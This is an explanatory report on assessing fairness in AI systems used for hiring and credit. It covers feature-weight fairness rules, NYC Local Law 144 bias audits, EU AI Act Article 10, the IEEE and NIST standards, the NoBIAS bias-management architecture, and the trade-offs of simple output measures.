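The study was designed to examine only judgements about outcomes. The researchers excluded four people who judged the model by which features it should use, and left out similar remarks by three others. Seven of the 30 participants therefore commented on the model's use of features although they were not asked to.

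In a second study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), participants could judge both how a similar model used its features and what outcomes it produced. Eighteen people without AI expertise wrote their own fairness criteria, with help from a researcher and a software tool. Of the 47 criteria they wrote, 18 concerned the model's use of features. Twelve people wrote criteria of this kind, 14 wrote criteria about outcomes, and 8 wrote both. The tool had a module for rules about features, which may have encouraged people to write them.

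Ten of the 18 rules about features simply banned some of them. Others were more elaborate. One participant wanted credit history and savings to count, gender and age to have a weight of zero, and credit history to have the largest weight of all. In a logistic regression model, anyone can check this by reading the weights:

w(credit history) ≠ 0, w(savings) ≠ 0, w(gender) = w(age) = 0, and w(credit history) > every other weight

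The check has three weaknesses. A weight depends on the units of its feature, so recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its weight by 1,000 without changing any prediction. A weight of zero on gender does not stop the model from using proxies for gender. These rules apply to the model as a whole, so they might not reveal that it relied on different features for different groups.

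### What the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, employers may use such a tool from that date only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and the employer has notified candidates. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, according to AGORA's summary, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*.

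The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection finalized the audit method in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), after two drafts and two public hearings. Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. An audit would therefore detect the bias in the classifier described earlier, which approved only Black men and white women.

A bigger weakness is that the audit calculates results for a tool rather than for each job, and can pool data from several employers. This allowed the pymetrics audit to report one selection rate per group across all its models. Bommasani and colleagues call for audits by position instead.

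For tools that only score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each scores above the median, but 15% of the first group and 5% of the second are in the top tenth. The impact ratio is 1. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 5/15, or 0.33. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a poor result can still comply with this law, though other discrimination laws apply.

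Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative". While the Act was still a draft, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, objected that this phrase leaves providers to decide what is sufficient.

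This duty covers who and what is in the data, not how the finished model uses each person's information. A lender could meet it and still build the postcode model. Postcodes and repayment records were equally informative about group 2 in that example, so even perfectly representative data would support either model.

Article 10 also allows providers, under certain conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. This matters because EU data protection law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity, and providers cannot compare ethnic groups by any measure without it.

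The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Under its original text, Article 10 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. To help providers comply, European standards bodies drafted prEN 18283, which covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias.

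Two voluntary documents cover more of the development process. IEEE 7003-2024, from the engineering association IEEE, describes how developers should identify the people a system affects, choose suitable data, define the limits of the system's use and record their decisions about bias. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, has separate items on evaluating fairness and bias and on explaining the model, so a developer can complete both without comparing explanations between groups.

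| Rule or standard | Status | On outputs | On inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Binding on employers in New York City | Impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems, once it applies | No set metric | Quality and representativeness of the data |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Voluntary | Evaluation suited to the system | Choice and representativeness of the data |
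| NIST framework | Voluntary | Evaluation of fairness and bias | Explanation of the model, as a separate item |

An auditor still has to turn such general duties into tests. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that regulations offer little guidance on how to break "fairness" down into measurable parts. Their firm, Eticas, grades a system by its worst result. In their worked example, which concerns privacy, an early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the prompts became more adversarial. The grade is based on the 84%, because the average of 45% would hide how often the model failed on the most adversarial prompts.

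By the same principle, a hiring tool's grade would be based on its ratio for the worst position instead of its ratio pooled across positions, with a correction for the number of tests, as in the pymetrics study.

### The NoBIAS architecture

Managing bias involves more than a single audit. Alvarez and colleagues describe an architecture for the whole process, developed by NoBIAS, an EU-funded research and training network that ran from January 2020 to June 2024. The architecture places a bias-management layer alongside the steps developers follow to build and use an AI system. This layer has three parts: understanding bias, mitigating it and accounting for it. A legal layer runs across all three.

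Understanding bias begins before anyone calculates a metric. Alvarez and colleagues advise developers to find out who created a data set and why, and to question its labels, such as rearrest, which stands in for reoffending in the COMPAS data.

At several later points, developers can use fairness metrics to detect bias, adjust the training data, constrain the training, correct a finished model and monitor its decisions. Attribution-based diagnostics need a trained model, so developers can use them only to test the model after training and to monitor it later. The Equal Treatment Inspector is suitable for monitoring.

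Accounting for bias means leaving a record that other people can examine. Such records include data sheets, which describe how a data set was created, and model cards, which describe a model's intended use and test results. Developers could also report input-use diagnostics next to error rates in these documents, but only if they choose to.

An AI system's outputs may not settle a discrimination case. According to Alvarez and colleagues, claimants in the EU have traditionally had to show a causal connection between a protected characteristic and the treatment they received. An AI system may instead rely on proxies for that characteristic, and the people it disadvantages may lack the information to prove this or even suspect it.

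NoBIAS combines methods from 15 research projects, which different industries can select from, and was not meant to be a single framework. This makes it adaptable, but two companies could both follow the architecture and run entirely different tests.

### The case for simple output measures

Lawmakers and developers prefer simple output measures partly because they require little data and computation. An impact ratio requires only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. By contrast, an exact Shapley calculation for one applicant with 20 features can require the model's output for 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of features, although software usually estimates the values from far fewer.

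A regulator, journalist or rejected applicant can also calculate selection rates without access to the model, if they have the decisions and each person's group.

Output measures match some legal tests directly. Local Law 144 prescribes the impact ratio, and a disparate-impact claim in the United States usually starts from a difference in outcomes. An employer that reported only attribution disparities would leave out the comparison of outcomes that these tests use. Luo and colleagues note that procedural fairness, by contrast, has no standard metrics.

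The results are also hard to dispute, since two auditors with the same counts will calculate the same ratio. Attributions are easier to dispute, because a different baseline can reverse their sign. Alvarez and colleagues point out that the company explaining a decision and the person affected by it often have opposing interests. A company that can choose its explanation method has a reason to pick the one that makes its model look best.

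People can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about how to interpret it, as the argument over COMPAS showed. Results from small groups are also hard to interpret. If an employer selects 15 of 30 men and 12 of 30 women, the impact ratio is exactly 0.8, and rejecting one more woman would lower it to 0.73. The gap in selection rates is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 13, so chance could easily explain it.

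Ferrara proposes replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group. The method uses a conventional test for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups, and identifies the smallest disparity detectable in the data. An auditor can then distinguish a group with no sign of disparity from one too small to judge.

The argument about access applies to outsiders. A bank testing its own lending model already has the model and its applicants' data, so it can change each applicant's postcode and compare the decisions. This takes only one extra prediction per applicant.
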